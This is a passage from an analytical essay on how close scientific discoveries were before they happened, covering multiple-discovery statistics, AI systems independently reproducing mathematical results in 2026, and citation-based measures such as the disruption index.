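The model gives every result the same *m*, which is plainly false. If 6 per cent of discoveries came from popular problems with an *m* of 1 and the rest had an *m* of 0.01, multiples would make up about 3 per cent of the total, close to the protein figure. But someone who solved a popular problem would have a 63 per cent chance of a rival, and everyone else a 1 per cent chance. The average of 6 per cent would be far too low for the first group and too high for the second. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know in advance will be important, and uncommon for others. An overall rate is therefore a poor guide to any one famous discovery.

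The count also depends on what one calls the same discovery. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), the historian Thomas Kuhn studied twelve men who each grasped some essential part of the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850. He found that they had started from different questions and said different things. One was a ship's doctor who had noticed the colour of sailors' blood in the tropics, and another measured the heat from stirring water. Their statements look like one law mainly to readers who learned the law later. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler similarly argued that many supposed duplicate inventions were different devices of the same general type.

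If two people independently reached different versions of a result, the existing literature may have been close to the ideas common to both but not to the rest. Their independent discovery therefore doesn't show that the literature was close to everything in the fullest version.

Another assumption is that the discoverers do not affect each other, but they read the same journals and hear the same gossip. A shared tip can raise the count by setting two teams to work in the same week, and news of a success lowers it by stopping everyone else. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner tested a version of the model in which each discovery makes another less likely because word of it spreads. They argued that this version described the historical record better than the plain Poisson model.

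News of a solution can greatly reduce the number of independent discoveries. A problem might be so close to being solved that, without such news, a second solver would succeed a year after the first on average. If the news reaches everyone within a month, there is only an 8 per cent chance that a second solver finishes in time. The other 92 per cent of such cases look like singletons. Merton was therefore right that singletons can hide many people who were close to a solution. The most useful modern studies are those that can identify some of these people.

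### How often someone else gets there

In the spring of 1966, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists about whether anyone had ever published their results before they could. In Clancy's account of the survey, 63 per cent said this had happened at least once, and 16 per cent more than once. The 63 per cent happens to equal the figure from Price's orchard, but it covers a whole career rather than a single discovery. Only 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them on the project they were then working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. The two answers are roughly consistent, since someone who carries out forty projects at that risk has a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once.

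Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used database records rather than memory to identify independent discoveries in structural biology between 1999 and 2017. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They customarily deposit each finished structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the paper appears. The deposits therefore reveal teams that finished the same work without knowing of each other, including those that came second. Hill and Stein found that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

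This is the best number available because it comes from a nearly complete census of one field, but it misses teams that gave up before depositing anything. Structural biology is also unusual in that everyone can see the open problems, because each protein without a known structure is one. In fields where much of the work is thinking of the question, two teams may be less likely to work on the same problem.

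Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words that more than one paper introduced to a field in the same year. They took papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 and picked out technical words that had not appeared in the field's papers between 1991 and 2006. A new word usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another discipline. Of the 3,488 new words that authors used again in a later year, 197 (5.6 per cent) had entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is nearer 2 or 3 per cent, because one author may have used a new word in two papers. A shared word is also weaker evidence than a shared solution, because two people can borrow the same term and do quite different things with it.

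Michaël Bikard used citations to find what he called twin papers. When later authors repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side in one bracket, they are probably crediting both with the same finding. Bikard's program found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They tended to have similar texts and close publication dates, and many appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. PubMed held 29.3 million papers, so fewer than one in a thousand had a twin. But the method works only if each paper has at least five citations and the program can read the full text of at least three papers that cite both. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers meet those conditions, so the pairs are useful as examples of independent discovery but a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

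Patents give the lowest figure of all. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so the patent office had to hold a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over roughly the same period, so Clancy puts the rate at 0.02 per cent. An interference was a formal legal contest, however, and applicants who learned of a rival early could narrow their claims or withdraw. Two inventors could also solve the same problem in ways that did not overlap legally. The figure is best read as a count of disputes. (Patent courts do treat near-simultaneous invention as some evidence that an invention was obvious.)

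### From a rate to a wait

To turn any of these rates into an expected wait, one needs to know how long rivals had to make the discovery independently. If *m* people on average make it during that window, then

expected wait = length of window / *m*.

Suppose a protein structure takes a year from start to publication. A rival could finish up to a year before or after the team without either hearing of the other's work, so the window is two years. With *m* at 0.06, the expected wait is 2 / 0.06, or about 33 years.

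Clancy gets a similar answer by a slightly different method, estimating that if a researcher abandons a typical idea, probably nobody else will publish it within twenty years. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have done so by then. If projects take two years rather than one, the chance rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

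The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of discovery never changes, though Clancy notes that it might. The wait would be shorter if something published next year made a hard result easy to reach, and longer if the field lost interest in the question. The 33-year estimate also averages over important and unimportant ideas, so it is too long for something like the structure of a protein that every drug company wants.

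The time between two discoveries is a very imprecise measure of how near a solution was when it comes from a single case, although people often treat it as a more direct one. They take two papers in the same month as a sign that the result was due, and a gap of thirty years as a sign that it was not. If the first discovery stayed completely unknown and the chance of another stayed constant, the average gap over many cases would equal the expected wait. Taken alone, the 34 years from Mendel's lectures to Correns's possible rediscovery are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with an expected wait of 9 to about 1,300 years.

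Short gaps are even less informative when news travels quickly. A second discovery counts as independent only if it happens before the discoverer hears about the first. If papers take a year to come out, every observed gap will be under a year, and the average will be about six months whether the expected wait for a second discovery is 33 years or 300. Second discoveries will be much rarer if the expected wait is 300 years, so a study that measures the gaps between multiple discoveries, but leaves out discoveries made only once, discards nearly all the evidence.

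Merton later reported that the discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of his multiples, and ten or more years apart in about a third. Long gaps are possible only when news travels slowly or nobody notices the first discovery, so they come disproportionately from older and more unusual cases.

### Cutting off the news

Wars and closed borders help avoid this problem because they keep researchers from learning what others have found. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two camps' papers also grew less alike each year until the war ended, whereas their work should have stayed similar if most discoveries were about to happen everywhere.

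During the Cold War, which lasted much longer, Soviet mathematicians built up whole subjects that had few specialists in the United States, according to George Borjas and Kirk Doran. These included parts of probability that grew out of Andrei Kolmogorov's work in Moscow. In 1990 the statistician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that he had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

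These cases are a strong argument against Merton's claim that all discoveries are potential multiples, but they do not show that the missing results were hard. Isolated groups come to work on different questions, so the Americans may have rarely attempted problems that Soviet mathematicians found natural.

Patent records also give evidence on reinvention over long periods, since inventors often fail to find earlier patents. Clancy uses the patents that examiners cited when they blocked later applications to estimate that inventors reinvent at most 8 per cent of patented inventions over a later decade. At face value, that rate implies an expected wait of 120 years or more before an invention is reinvented. But many capable inventors search the records, find the earlier patent and never start, so the true wait could be much shorter. Sonja Lück and colleagues found that the number of later applications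 that clashed with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent when the patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them. Some of the clashes had evidently happened because the second inventor could not have known about the first application.

### Discoveries that nobody else was near

Being a singleton is only weak evidence that a discovery would have taken decades to arrive without the person who made it, although famous singletons are the obvious candidates. In the Poisson model, 58 per cent of discoveries are singletons when *m* is 1, and 97 per cent are when *m* is 0.06. Finding only one discoverer therefore favours the low value by less than two to one, whereas finding two or more favours the high value by about fourteen to one. News of a discovery increases this asymmetry, since it turns many would-be multiples into singletons.

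Historians can estimate this better by looking at what others in the field were doing. Albert Einstein wrote in 1955 that special relativity had been "ripe for discovery in 1905". Hendrik Lorentz already had the key equations, and Henri Poincaré had gone further with them. General relativity is a better candidate for a discovery that nobody else was about to make, even though it appears to have been made twice. David Hilbert submitted a paper with closely related field equations in November 1915, five days before Einstein submitted his. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in Göttingen that summer, so his paper is little evidence of how long the theory would have taken to appear without Einstein.

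The most informative singletons are those the field ignored, because research then continued almost as if the discovery had never happened. Barbara McClintock reported around 1950 that some genetic elements in maize can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Most geneticists made little use of the finding, and molecular biologists came across mobile DNA in bacteria in the late 1960s while studying other things. This suggests that without McClintock's work, the field would have waited about twenty years for the discovery. Mendel's case suggests a wait of at least 34 years. Neither discovery is typical, because the lack of interest that lets us measure the wait also lengthened it. Geneticists who were keen to answer McClintock's question would presumably have paid attention to her answer.

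The shape of the Earth is perhaps the discovery that went longest without being made again independently. Greek philosophers had concluded by the fourth century BC that the Earth was a sphere. Chinese astronomers kept excellent records of eclipses, but they still generally worked with a flat Earth when Jesuit missionaries brought them the idea around 1600. As far as anyone can tell, most people who have known that the Earth is round learned it, directly or indirectly, from the Greeks. The content gap looks tiny to us because we already know that the curved shadow on the Moon during a lunar eclipse is the shadow of a round Earth.

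### When AI systems find the same result

Since 2026, some of the most striking independent discoveries of the same result have come from AI systems. Soon after OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, employees of its competitor Anthropic said that their model Claude Mythos could disprove it too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, copies of the model worked on the problem in isolation, then one copy summarised the most promising ideas and passed them to further copies. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well.

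This counts as the same discovery if the question is whether Erdős's conjecture was true, but not if the question is how badly it fails. Erdős had conjectured that *n* points have at most *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs at distance one, for some constant *C*. OpenAI's construction far exceeds this, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. A one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, appears to be the simpler proof from the Mythos runs. It shows that no constant *C* works, but it does not reach *n*^(1 + δ) for any fixed δ above zero. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a computer-checked version of Alpöge's argument, notes that he gave up the stronger result to use more elementary methods.

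It is also doubtful that the second proof was independent in Merton's sense. Alpöge has said that he gave the model a generic prompt and no internet access, so it probably had no chance to read OpenAI's paper. But the people who ran it knew that an AI system had already refuted the conjecture. According to OpenAI's announcement, the prevailing belief until then was that the known constructions were essentially the best possible, so few people would have spent a large computing budget trying to refute the conjecture a month earlier.

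The expected wait, as above, is 1/(*np*). The Mythos runs show that *p*, the chance that a serious attempt succeeds, was fairly high for a good model in the spring of 2026. They provide almost no evidence about *n*, the number of attempts that people would have made, because the announcement prompted the attempt.

That summer Alpöge repeated the exercise on a larger scale. OpenAI had announced that an early version of its model Astra had solved ten major open problems, at a computing cost of about $2,000. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that within 24 hours he had solved five of the ten with Claude Fable, again without internet access. He thought the two models had found basically the same argument for only one of the five, a conjecture of Ehrhart about the volume of convex shapes. His other four solutions seem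 to be different from Astra's, which suggests that those problems had more than one short route from the existing literature to a solution.

But these ten were the problems that Astra had solved, so they were not a fair sample of open problems. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Problems that one strong model can solve are likely to suit another, so measuring how much the models' abilities overlap would require running both on every problem tried, including the failures. There is also some evidence that, without Astra, at least one of the ten would have taken longer to solve. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had worked for years on one of them, a question about repeated quantum games. About a month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on it and the model made little progress, although Alpöge's Fable run did solve it.

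Sometimes both discoverers use the same model. On 23 July 2026 Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof that an efficient form of unclonable encryption, which stops an eavesdropper from making two readable copies of a message, can be secure without unproven assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result 3 hours and 18 minutes later. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* confirms that neither team knew about the other. They learned of the overlap only because another student received a draft of one proof the same afternoon he heard about the other.

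The teams still had much in common. Both had heard the problem at the same talk in Berkeley earlier that month, both built on a scheme that Anne Broadbent and others had published that year, and both credit the central idea to the same AI model, which Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. But Ananth and Sahai used the model through a system that has models propose and criticise solutions, while Ragavan directed it himself in two-hour stretches.

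When two runs of the same model both solve a problem, the second success adds little evidence that the problem was easy. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new model is capable of solving a certain problem, and that a capable model succeeds in nine runs out of ten. Before anyone tries, the chance that a given run succeeds is 9 per cent. After one run succeeds, the chance for the next is 90 per cent, because the first success shows that the model is capable. Anyone who treated the two runs as independent would have put the chance of both succeeding below 1 per cent, and would wrongly conclude that the problem must have been very easy.

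For the content gap, the two encryption papers count as little more than one discovery. Broadbent's reaction is probably better evidence, since she said she would normally give this kind of work to a graduate student. For the expected wait, the two teams count separately because each chose the problem and ran the model without the other. If Ananth and Sahai had not found the result, it would have come three hours later. But the wait was that short only once a capable model was available and the speaker in Berkeley had described the problem, so this does not show that the result was three hours away in 2025.

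### Announcements hours apart

Two discoveries can coincide because rumours of one prompted work on the other, so close dates don't show that they were independent. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results, obtained with Alpöge, 12 hours earlier. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The rumours turned out to concern Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI's agents, about 10,000 of them running at once, found their solution four days after the effort began.

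The two teams also proved different theorems. Alpöge and Buckmaster showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents showed this for Euler without a force and for Navier–Stokes with one. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the other team's work before it was released, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from that team's use of its products helped to improve its models. The teams also had a common source. According to the European Mathematical Society (2026), OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had already suggested. That earlier work is therefore better evidence that a solution was near than the closeness of the two announcements.

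On 20 November 2026, a human proof and an AI proof of the same famous conjecture seemed to appear at the same time. Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it with Claude, in about 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. A few hours later, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that set out to prove the generalised hypothesis by a different route. The next day, the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified that Alpöge's code proves the Riemann hypothesis, as Torres (2026) records in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

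*Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) explains the timing. The draft was "all human, with no AI", and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been checking it for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before telling anyone, but now it seemed best to release the draft as it was. The few hours between the announcements are therefore the time Vakil took to react. Masullo had worked for twelve years, whereas Alpöge's timeline shows less than six weeks from Claude's first involvement to the proof, according to *6周AI协作撞上12年深耕，数学界迎来“黎曼猜想”证明双方案*, a Chinese newspaper report by 胡 (2026).

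It is also too early to call this a multiple, because Masullo's draft is not yet a proof. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The Taiwanese report *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026) adds that the chapter meant to derive the conclusion is still a placeholder, and that Masullo says the manuscript is nowhere near ready to submit. If he had a complete argument in November, the expected wait for a human proof was about a year, the time he needed for polishing. If a serious gap remains, nobody knows how long the wait would have been.

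Finishing Masullo's draft now may not show how close it was to a solution. The mathematical physicist John Baez noticed that some AI agents people had asked to repair its argument switched halfway through to Alpöge and Claude's proof.

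## What citations reveal about a discovery's sources

Dates can show that several people were close to a result, but not which earlier work they built on. Citations supply some of that information. Researchers can map the published work behind a solution by following its references, then the references in those papers, and so on. A program can do this for millions of papers without anyone reading them. But authors cite some works they barely used and omit others they depended on, and the program cannot detect either problem.

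### Checking citations against a written history

In 1964 Eugene Garfield, who had recently launched the Science Citation Index, asked whether a computer could write the history of science. In *The Use of Citation Data in Writing the History of Science*, Garfield, Sher and Torpie (1964) tested the idea on *The Genetic Code*, Isaac Asimov's popular book about how biologists learned that DNA directs the making of proteins. They picked out 40 discoveries that Asimov described, from the isolation of the first amino acids in 1820 to the first deciphered "word" of the code in the early 1960s. Asimov had drawn 43 connections between them, 29 explicitly and 14 implicitly. The team then found the 65 papers that reported the discoveries and checked which cited which.

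Citations confirmed 28 of Asimov's 43 connections, or 65 per cent, far more than the three or so expected by chance. The 40 discoveries form 780 possible pairs, and citations linked 59 of these pairs. If those 59 links had been placed at random, about three would have matched Asimov's connections.

Only 15 of the 28 were direct citations, however. The team traced the other 13 through a later paper by the same authors, a paper by someone else, or an acknowledgement that gave no reference. With enough intermediate steps one can connect almost any two papers in a field, so 15 out of 43 is the stricter figure.

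The other 31 citation links had no counterpart in the book. Asimov wrote largely from memory, and some of these links were probably real influences that he had forgotten or had no room for. The team also used citations to find a 1956 paper by Alexander Rich and David Davies that they thought belonged in the history. It showed that two synthetic strands of RNA can form a double helix, as DNA does.

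Eleven of the discoveries on Asimov's list cited none of the earlier ones, and Garfield and colleagues took this as a sign that the eleven had brought in fundamentally new information. That may be true of some of them, but the lack of citations is weak evidence for it, because a discovery can draw on work that the list leaves out. Mendel's work is among the eleven. The only earlier discovery on the list was the isolation of amino acids, which was unrelated to his work on peas. Mendel did discuss earlier plant breeders, but the list doesn't include them.

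None of the other papers in the network cited Mendel either. Much of the work depended on his laws, but they had become so familiar that nobody needed to cite them. A missing citation can therefore mean either that the author had never heard of the source or that the source was too well known to need citing.

### Main path analysis

Garfield later called such maps *historiographs*. A historiograph of 40 discoveries fits on a large sheet of paper, but one of 4,000 papers is unreadable. Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian proposed a way to simplify large historiographs in *Connectivity in a Citation Network* (1989), using Garfield's DNA data as their example. Their method, *main path analysis*, follows the citations that lie on the most paths between the oldest papers and the newest.

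Suppose that paper E solves a problem. E cites C and D, D cites B and C, and B and C both cite A. Three routes lead from A to E. Two of them use the link between A and C, so that link gets a count of 2, as does the link between D and E. Every other link gets a count of 1. In one common version of the method, the main path is the route whose counts add up to the most:

| Route | Counts of its links | Total |
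|---|---|---|
| A → B → D → E | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 |
| A → C → D → E | 2 + 1 + 2 | 5 |
| A → C → E | 2 + 1 | 3 |

The main path runs through C and D and leaves out B. But the counts depend only on which papers cite which. If D's central idea came from B and D cited C for a definition, the result would be the same. Adding up the counts also favours long routes over short ones. Main path analysis is therefore a good way to decide what to read first, but it does a poor job of identifying which papers contained parts of the solution.

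### The disruption index

Other researchers have tried to measure from citations how far a paper departs from the work before it. The best-known attempt is the *disruption index*, or CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017 and others soon applied to papers. It rests on the idea that a paper which changes the direction of a field makes its own sources obsolete, so that later authors cite the paper and stop citing what it was built on. The formula is

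CD = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

where

- *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references,
- *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and
- *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The score runs from −1, for a paper that later authors always cite together with its sources, to 1, for a paper that they cite without ever citing its sources. Analysts often count only citations from the first five years after publication.

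Suppose 70 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 30 cite the paper and at least one of its references, and 100 cite only the references. The paper's score is (70 − 30) / (70 + 30 + 100) = 0.2. If its references had been more famous, so that 900 papers cited only them, the score would have been 0.04.

All three counts are of later papers, so the index measures how a field received a result and cannot show what was within reach beforehand. A paper that nobody cites during the five years scores zero at best, however original it is. A clear survey of known results can score well, even with a content gap of zero, because people find it convenient to cite the survey instead of the originals.

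The disruption index may not measure even reception in the intended sense. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, describe the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that Nobel Prize-winning papers score highly, while others found that they score no higher than a typical comparison paper. The team plans to ask immunologists to name revolutionary papers in their field, then compare those papers' scores with the rest. They plan to contact about 18,000 researchers and expect fewer than 3 per cent, or roughly 500 people, to complete the survey.

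In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) object to an article in *Science* that used the index to argue that researchers become less disruptive with age, and linked the trend to the absence of mandatory retirement. According to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors concluded that a high disruption score in the social sciences usually reflects relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore each other. If they are right, some high-scoring papers are closer to rediscoveries than to breakthroughs.

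### Discoverers who cite each other

The index does particularly badly when two teams make the same discovery at the same time. On 11 November 1974, two groups of physicists announced the same particle, which did not fit the accepted theory that matter contained three kinds of quark. Their papers appeared in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters* and cited each other. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* that this mutual citation moved the papers from the top 1 to 4 per cent of disruption scores to the bottom 1 per cent.

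The earlier example shows how a single reference can do this. Suppose the paper that scored 0.2 has a twin, and its authors add a reference to the twin before publication. Of the 70 later papers that cited the paper but none of its other references, 60 also cite the twin, so they now count as citing both the paper and one of its references. Another 20 papers cite only the twin. The counts become 10, 90 and 120, and the score falls to (10 − 90) / 220, or −0.36.

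Something similar happened to the papers that proposed how elementary particles get their mass. François Englert and Robert Brout published the idea in 1964, a few weeks before Peter Higgs, and the discovery led to a Nobel Prize in 2013. In *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn calculated a score of 0.15 for Englert and Brout's paper (in the top 2.8 per cent) and −0.27 for Higgs's (in the bottom 0.1 per cent). They also examined 57 milestone physics papers that scored in the lowest tenth, and attributed 25 of the low scores to citations between simultaneous discoverers or between parts of a series by one team.

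They propose a replacement, the embedding disruptiveness measure, which uses the whole citation network instead of a paper's immediate neighbours. A program follows random chains of citations through the network and learns two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each paper. The *past vector* **p** represents the work the paper builds on. The *future vector* **f** represents the work that builds on the paper, and training brings it close to the average past vector of those later papers. The score is

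1 − cos(**f**, **p**)

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If later papers draw on the same sources as the original, the score is near zero. If they draw on quite different ones, it rises towards 2. One extra citation between twins makes little difference. Both the Englert–Brout and the Higgs papers score 0.96, and the two papers of November 1974 come out in the top 5 to 7 per cent. Nobel Prize-winning papers also score significantly higher than others on this measure, which was not true of the old index in the same data.

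Two papers that had the same effect on a field should have similar future vectors, so the method can also be used to search for simultaneous discoveries. Kim and colleagues found 18,417 candidate pairs, checked 80 of the most cited by hand, and confirmed 64. But they use "simultaneous discovery" loosely. Their examples include papers by Sheldon Glashow and Steven Weinberg that appeared six years apart, and two papers on the same theory of electrons that share an author, Walter Kohn. Before using such a pair as evidence that a solution was near, one would still need to check that the discoveries were the same and that the authors worked independently.

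The new measure fixes the problem with twins but still depends on what happened after publication. It also leaves out papers with very few citations and cannot match discoveries made in communities that never cite each other.

Using a language model to rate papers avoids the need for later citations. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares both citation measures with ratings from GPT-4o mini, which was given only each paper's title and abstract. However, the papers came from a machine-learning conference between 2017 and 2025, and the model was released in 2024. It may well have learned in training which of the older papers became famous. If so, its ratings also partly reflect how the papers were received.

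### Papers with no references

The largest dispute about the disruption index concerns missing data. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average score had fallen for decades, across almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Newspapers and politicians took this to mean that science was running out of new ideas.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bug in plotting software had hidden the top bar of the original charts. The missing bar contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a perfect score of 1. The paper also reports that, in a similar database, 97 per cent of the papers with perfect scores had no recorded references. Without references, *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ must both be zero, so a single citation is enough for a score of 1.

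Most of these papers did have references, but the databases had failed to record them. Holst and colleagues looked up the originals of 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Such gaps have become less common as record-keeping has improved, and this alone can produce a decline. If the share of papers without recorded references falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and all other papers average zero, the overall average drops from 0.1 to 0.01 with no change in the science. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number for each paper the same, and got almost the same decline as in the real data.

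Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline persists in their critics' own statistical model, and that the critics' data contained three times as many works without references as theirs. *Nature* published a further exchange in the debate on 12 August 2026. According to INSEAD, where Park works, one in five items in the critics' sample was an editorial, obituary, book review or other non-research item. Park estimates that the remaining decline is about as large as the difference between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. The critics' 2024 title called the artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but the title that VUB (2026), their university in Brussels, gives for the *Nature* version is more cautious, saying that artefacts "can partially drive" it.

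The two sides now seem to disagree mainly about the size of the effect. Even the remaining decline might not reflect a change in ideas, because reference lists have grown longer. A later author is more likely to cite at least one of fifty references than at least one of five, which raises *n*ⱼ. A paper whose references are missing will get the highest possible disruption score, which can mislead anyone judging a single discovery.

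### Rare combinations of sources

A score based on a paper's references can be computed the day the paper appears, before the field has reacted to it. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues used the references of 17.9 million papers to measure how unusual each paper's sources were.

Their unit is a pair of journals that appear in the same reference list. For each pair, they counted how many times papers published in a given year cited the two journals together. They then shuffled the citations at random many times, keeping the number of references in each paper and the number of citations to each paper the same, and counted again. The score for the pair is

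*z* = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

If papers cite two journals together 40 times in a year, and the shuffled versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, then *z* is −3 and the combination is unusually rare. A pair with 500 joint citations, a shuffled average of 300 and a standard deviation of 40 has a *z* of 5 and is very conventional. A paper that cites 20 different journals has 190 pairs, each with its own *z*. Uzzi and colleagues used the median *z* to describe how conventional a paper is overall, and the 10th percentile to describe its most unusual combinations.

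Most papers were highly conventional. The most successful ones typically combined very conventional sources overall with a few unusual pairs of sources. About 9 per cent of papers with both features became "hits", meaning that they were among the most cited 5 per cent of their field and year, compared with only about 2 per cent of papers with neither feature. Because hits are defined by citations, this pattern is evidence about influence and doesn't show how hard the papers were to produce.

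A combination can be rare because it is difficult, because it is useless, or because researchers in the two fields don't know each other. Common combinations can also go unnoticed for a long time, as did the two number-theory theorems that together solve Erdős Problem 281.

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which uses tools from algebraic number theory, is closer to what Uzzi and colleagues had in mind. It relies on infinite towers of number fields, which are larger and larger extensions of the rational numbers. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that mathematicians had used such towers since the 1980s to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. One of the nine authors, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He had thought of letting their degree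 grow, as the AI's proof does, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. For him, then, making the combination work was harder than thinking of it, which a count of journal pairs could not have shown.

### Works that an AI system has read but does not cite

In the same collection of remarks, the number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood writes that OpenAI's paper does not properly reference a history of closely related ideas. Professional norms require mathematicians to cite whatever influenced them, so if a human author had left out such work, mathematicians would assume that the author did not know it and had found the ideas independently. But the AI model, she writes, is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

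Some invented rates illustrate her point. Suppose careful human authors fail to cite one in twenty of the sources they used, and never cite a source they do not know. A missing citation is then twenty times as likely if the author did not know the source as if the author used it. Now suppose an AI system fails to cite four in five of the works that shaped its argument. A missing citation is then only 1.25 times as likely if the system did not use the work as if it did, so it is almost no evidence of independence. Nobody has measured the real rates, but the rate for AI systems could easily be high. A model does not keep a list of what it learned from each paper during training, so Aletheia had no record of the 1981 remark that it apparently repeated.

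The unit distance proof has several possible sources of this kind. Alon and colleagues point out that a key step resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh about a different property of number fields. They also say that the model used a weaker version of a method from a 2021 paper by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows that it drew on that work. The group says only that one can attribute the ideas to these authors "at least in retrospect". They chose the sources after reading the proof, and a resemblance found this way does not show that the model relied on them.

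Missing references can also distort the scores in opposite directions, making the same result look like a complete break with the past on one measure and like routine work on another. If the paper that scored 0.2 had listed no references, all 100 papers that cite it would count towards *n*ᵢ and the other counts would be zero, so its score would be 1. Under Uzzi's measure, if an AI's paper on a geometry problem cites the earlier geometry but not the number theory it borrowed, the rare pairs of journals could disappear and the paper would look conventional.

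Automated checks that compare a paper with earlier work can also be misled by missing citations. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) treats a paper as novel only relative to some body of earlier work. One of its tests removes the works a paper cites from the comparison set, which should make any sensible measure rate the paper as more novel. The rating will rise by accident in the same way if someone builds the comparison set from an AI-written paper's own references and the AI has left out its closest predecessors.

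A fuller list of references from the system would help readers but would not settle where the ideas came from. A model can search for related papers after finishing a proof, so neither the presence nor the absence of a citation shows whether it used the work. Alon and colleagues wrote their own version of the unit distance proof with 37 references, many of them to the number theory behind it. A list like theirs is a better starting point for estimating the content gap, because the gap depends on what was in print, not on what the model used.

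## Predicting a discovery from the papers that came before it

Citation measures look back from a discovery to its sources. Another method uses only the papers published before a cutoff date. A program lists the links that nobody had yet made, such as those between known drugs and the diseases they might treat, and ranks them by likelihood. If the later discovery ranks near the top, it was partly predictable from the earlier papers. This method works only for discoveries that can be written as a link between two things, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and materials science.

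### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

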